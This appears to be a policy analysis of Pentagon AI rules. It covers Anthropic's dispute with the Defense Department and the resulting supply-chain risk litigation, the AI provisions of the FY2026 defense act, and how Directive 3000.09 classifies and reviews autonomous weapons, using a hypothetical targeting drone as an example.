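Anthropic already had such restrictions in a Pentagon contract. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, explains that under a July 2025 agreement, Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified government networks. The agreement barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to waive both limits, and Anthropic refused.

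Covington published its post before the designation but after the first public signs of the dispute. According to the encyclopedia entry *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, Semafor reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and the department were in conflict over Anthropic's policies on lethal force. Covington's lawyers quoted Hegseth's promise not to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars," but did not mention the conflict.

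Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to describe what happened next. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, 24 days after Covington's post, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

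Under the standard clause that Mayer Brown describes, other contractors must check a government database for new exclusion orders at least every three months. If they find they have used an excluded product on a contract, they have three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for fixing it. Companies could still use Claude in business unrelated to their defense contracts. Amodei (2026) stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers unaffected.

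The Pentagon's main argument is that the government should have the final say on how it uses technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom the CDAO reports, made this argument, according to a person who described the discussions to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Thayer's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, likewise argues that no company should "dictate the terms of war" and that the job belongs to the government, including Congress. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to make a company that produces, say, logistics software for the Army stop using Claude.

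The Pentagon justified that step on security grounds, arguing that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do what the military needed. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified networks, Newsday reported. If that is true, it largely removes the concern that Anthropic might sabotage a system already in use. It is less reassuring about later versions, which Anthropic would design and which the Pentagon wanted within 30 days of release.

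The California court that had blocked the parallel determination in March ruled for Anthropic again on August 27, 2026. Judge Rita Lin decided all but one of the company's claims in its favor, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security."

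The appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The supply-chain law at issue covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that all of this requires hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulating something can simply mean controlling it skillfully, so the company's motives did not matter. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national security work, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

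Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Under the majority's reading, she argued, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. If she is right about its effect, the ruling matters to every AI developer with a usage policy, including many of the companies Covington writes for.

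On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

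For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but in April the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, restored its access to Anthropic's products. The National Security Agency, although part of the Defense Department, has used the company's Claude Mythos model, and Breaking Defense reported that NSPM-11 allows a waiver for it.

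### Covington's silence on the dispute

Covington does not appear to have published anything about the dispute. The front page of its blog had no posts on the subject in mid-November 2026, and the blog's AI page listed none in October. The AI page is incomplete, since it omits the February post on the strategy, but a post on a subject this important to contractors would be hard to miss. Mayer Brown published its guidance within a week of the formal determination.

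Covington did cover a related GSA contract clause, announced in final form on September 28, which deals with protecting government data in large language models. In March, GSA had proposed requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful Government purpose," according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). By June it had pulled back from that broad license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Covington's blog did not, however, cover the exclusion of a major AI supplier from defense work.

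### What Covington expected from the 2026 defense act

Based on the strategy, Covington also suggested that the Pentagon might carry out two sections of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 in a way that "favors speed and fewer constraints on use." Section 1513 concerns AI security standards, and section 1533 creates a team drawn from across the department to write a common method for assessing AI models. That method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

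This was a sensible inference, and the strategy supports it more strongly than the post suggests. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing department AI guidance into line with the strategy, which Covington did not mention. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive either section, because both are statutes. But Congress left the standards to the Pentagon, which can comply by writing undemanding ones.

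A later decision about a different program fits the forecast. During 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive information. Covington reported in September that the suspension had lasted several months and that contractors still faced uncertainty. The suspension suggests that the Pentagon is willing to delay security requirements for suppliers, but it is only indirect evidence about AI.

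Covington expects the House Armed Services Committee to open significantly more investigations from January 2027. Adam Smith, the Democrat seeking to chair the committee, has promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon and wants to revive an investigations subcommittee defunct since 2019.

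## What do the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require, and what has Covington said about them?

Covington has published very little about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The firm does not appear to have written a post on the directive's January 2023 update. Its clearest comments are in a post on the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which mentions the directive twice, each time in a single bullet point.

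The first bullet point concerns section 1066 of that act, which requires annual reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has reviewed, approved, rejected or waived through under the directive. The second concerns section 1531, an initiative to make military AI easier to use, which includes writing guidance on human oversight based on the directive. Covington lists both among provisions that set safety guidelines and ensure human oversight. That description overstates section 1066, because a reporting requirement sets no standard for weapons. The post doesn't explain what the directive requires, so a drone maker couldn't tell from it whether a product needs special approval.

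The February 2026 post by Lee and colleagues on the Pentagon's AI strategy does not mention the directive, although projects such as Swarm Forge could well produce weapons that fall under it. In October 2026, the AI page of Inside Government Contracts listed no other post on autonomous systems. As of early December, Covington's latest NDAA posts covered subjects such as cost accounting and foreign ownership. By contrast, Crowell & Moring told clients in June that President Trump had ordered a new version of the directive.

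Covington's silence on the directive is not evidence of a view. The directive places duties on Pentagon offices, not suppliers, so the firm may have thought it less urgent for clients, or may advise on it privately.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets after activation with no "further intervention by an operator." The definition also covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can watch and stop from attacking.

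A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only targets an operator has selected. It can still perform other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, determining when to fire, and homing in. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as one model of tank. A missile sent to destroy any tank of that model it finds is therefore autonomous.

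The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on intention. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and they count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile will find only the chosen target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous could technically act autonomously, and only doctrine keeps them in the semi-autonomous category.

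The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 update, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion of non-weapon systems probably matters more to Covington's software clients. A program that only recommends targets to an officer may fall outside the directive, even if the officer nearly always accepts the recommendations.

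### Human judgment and the "human in the loop"

The Pentagon does not require a "human in the loop," meaning a person who approves each strike, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 update, noted that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive doesn't use it either.

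The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate." Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who wrote that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but need not control it manually. For example, a commander could study an area, conclude that only enemy vehicles are there, and release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

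This rule is much looser than requiring a human in the loop, and it is vague enough for the Pentagon to accept quite different designs. It still has practical consequences because the directive attaches tests and approvals to it. Operators must have an interface they can understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

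### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

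Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that target only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by targeting only materiel
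- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include some kinds of electronic jamming

These weapons are exempt only from the senior review. The military must still test them, review their legality, and design them to allow appropriate human judgment. It must also document why an exemption applies.

Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver provision does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. Because no statute requires the review, the Barrier Removal Board might offer another way to avoid it.

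### An example: a drone that picks its own targets

Suppose a company offers the Army an armed drone that searches for armored vehicles. An operator sets the type of vehicle, a search area of ten square kilometers and a time limit. The drone then selects which vehicles to strike and attacks them without further approval from the operator.

The drone is an autonomous weapon, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target the operator has selected. A stop button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still be an autonomous weapon. None of the exemptions fits, because the drone attacks vehicles instead of defending a base, crew or other vehicle, and it uses lethal force.

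The Army, not the company, would have to submit the drone for senior review. If the Army paid to develop it, the first review would come before formal development, which for most smaller programs begins after the preliminary design review. The three officials would check the design, the test plans, the risks to anything that is not a target, and a preliminary legal review. A company that had already built the drone with its own money might face only the second review, since the directive requires both for weapons that will "be developed and then fielded by DoD." The Army could use the drone in tests and experiments before the second review, because these do not count as fielding.

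Plans are enough for the first review, but for the second, the Army would have to show that the drone works. The company would probably have to supply much of the evidence.

| What the officials must verify | Evidence the company could supply |
|---|---|
| The drone performs reliably in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures | Trials with decoys, camouflage, jamming and civilian trucks nearby |
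| Commanders can keep its use of force within their intentions | Flight records showing that it broke off or asked for instructions at the edge of its area |
| Trained operators understand it and can deactivate it | Trials with soldiers at the controls instead of the company's engineers |
| The military can quickly correct unintended behavior | A timed demonstration of reprogramming |
| It resists tampering and cyberattack | Results of repeated security tests, including attempts to feed it false data |

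The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and it explicitly rejects minimizing risk by never attacking anything. The company therefore could not tell from the directive alone whether mistaking one truck in a thousand for an armored vehicle would be acceptable.

Even after approval, the Army would have to test that critical safety features still worked after each software update. The drone would need a new senior review if the company changed the drone's algorithms, targets or operating environment substantially from what officials had approved. This could seriously constrain a company used to releasing new AI models every few months.

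Suppose the company changes the drone so that it shows the vehicles it finds on a screen, and the operator must select each one before the drone can strike it. The drone is now semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even though it still tracks the vehicle and guides itself to the target. A drone that also keeps the original mode still needs approval, and commanders need that approval before they modify the semi-autonomous version to choose targets by itself.

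### The dispute over the 2023 update

Lauren Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), explained that Pentagon policy required the Department of Defense to update or cancel the first version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as it reached its tenth anniversary. She thought the timing was perfect because both AI and the department's structure had changed.

Pentagon officials presented the update as modest. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023), and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Garamone (2023), writing for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, also reported that the core of the policy was unchanged. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, compared the two versions closely in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and noted that the wording on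 human judgment had stayed the same.

The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), referred to a "human operator," while the 2023 definition refers only to an "operator." This change is less important than it looks because the new directive defines an operator as a person, so a second AI system could not fill the role.

The update made the process easier to follow. It created a working group of government officials and military staff who can tell a military service whether a planned weapon needs senior review and what problems the reviewers might raise. Companies cannot consult the group directly, so they would have to ask their military customer to do it.

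Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still applied only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. It also objected that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons for law enforcement or border control. The group wanted transparent reviews, few waivers, and national law with prohibitions. Human Rights Watch and the officials agreed that the policy was largely unchanged since 2012, but disagreed about whether the 2012 policy had been good enough.

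### The update ordered in 2026

Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) that the Pentagon's January AI strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. This seems mistaken. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive containing that requirement, which would make little sense if the strategy had already replaced it. The strategy's emphasis on speed could still affect how strictly officials apply the requirement.

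In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update its rules on autonomous weapons, and called for annual reviews. The new version must account for rapid advances in AI and respect the chain of command. As of early December, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued it, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, warning that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary would have a reason to manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing an accident, because an ally might respond by restricting American access to its bases or airspace. He asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

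### What Congress requires, and what it may add

Congress has not set general rules for autonomous weapons, but it has gradually made the Pentagon disclose more about how it uses the directive. Basumallik and colleagues describe three steps. The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added the annual reports that Covington mentioned, which are required through 2029. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, including the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

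Under the last requirement, the Pentagon does not have to notify the committees again if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update in that case and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

Both chambers' armed services committees proposed going further in their drafts of the 2027 act. The House committee would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee's draft is much more detailed. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write the senior review into law, require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision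 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted text based largely on a Democratic bill. As of July, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the draft.

If the Senate version became law, neither Hegseth nor the Barrier Removal Board could cancel the senior review on their own authority. The draft does not directly address the directive's existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one. The draft would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.
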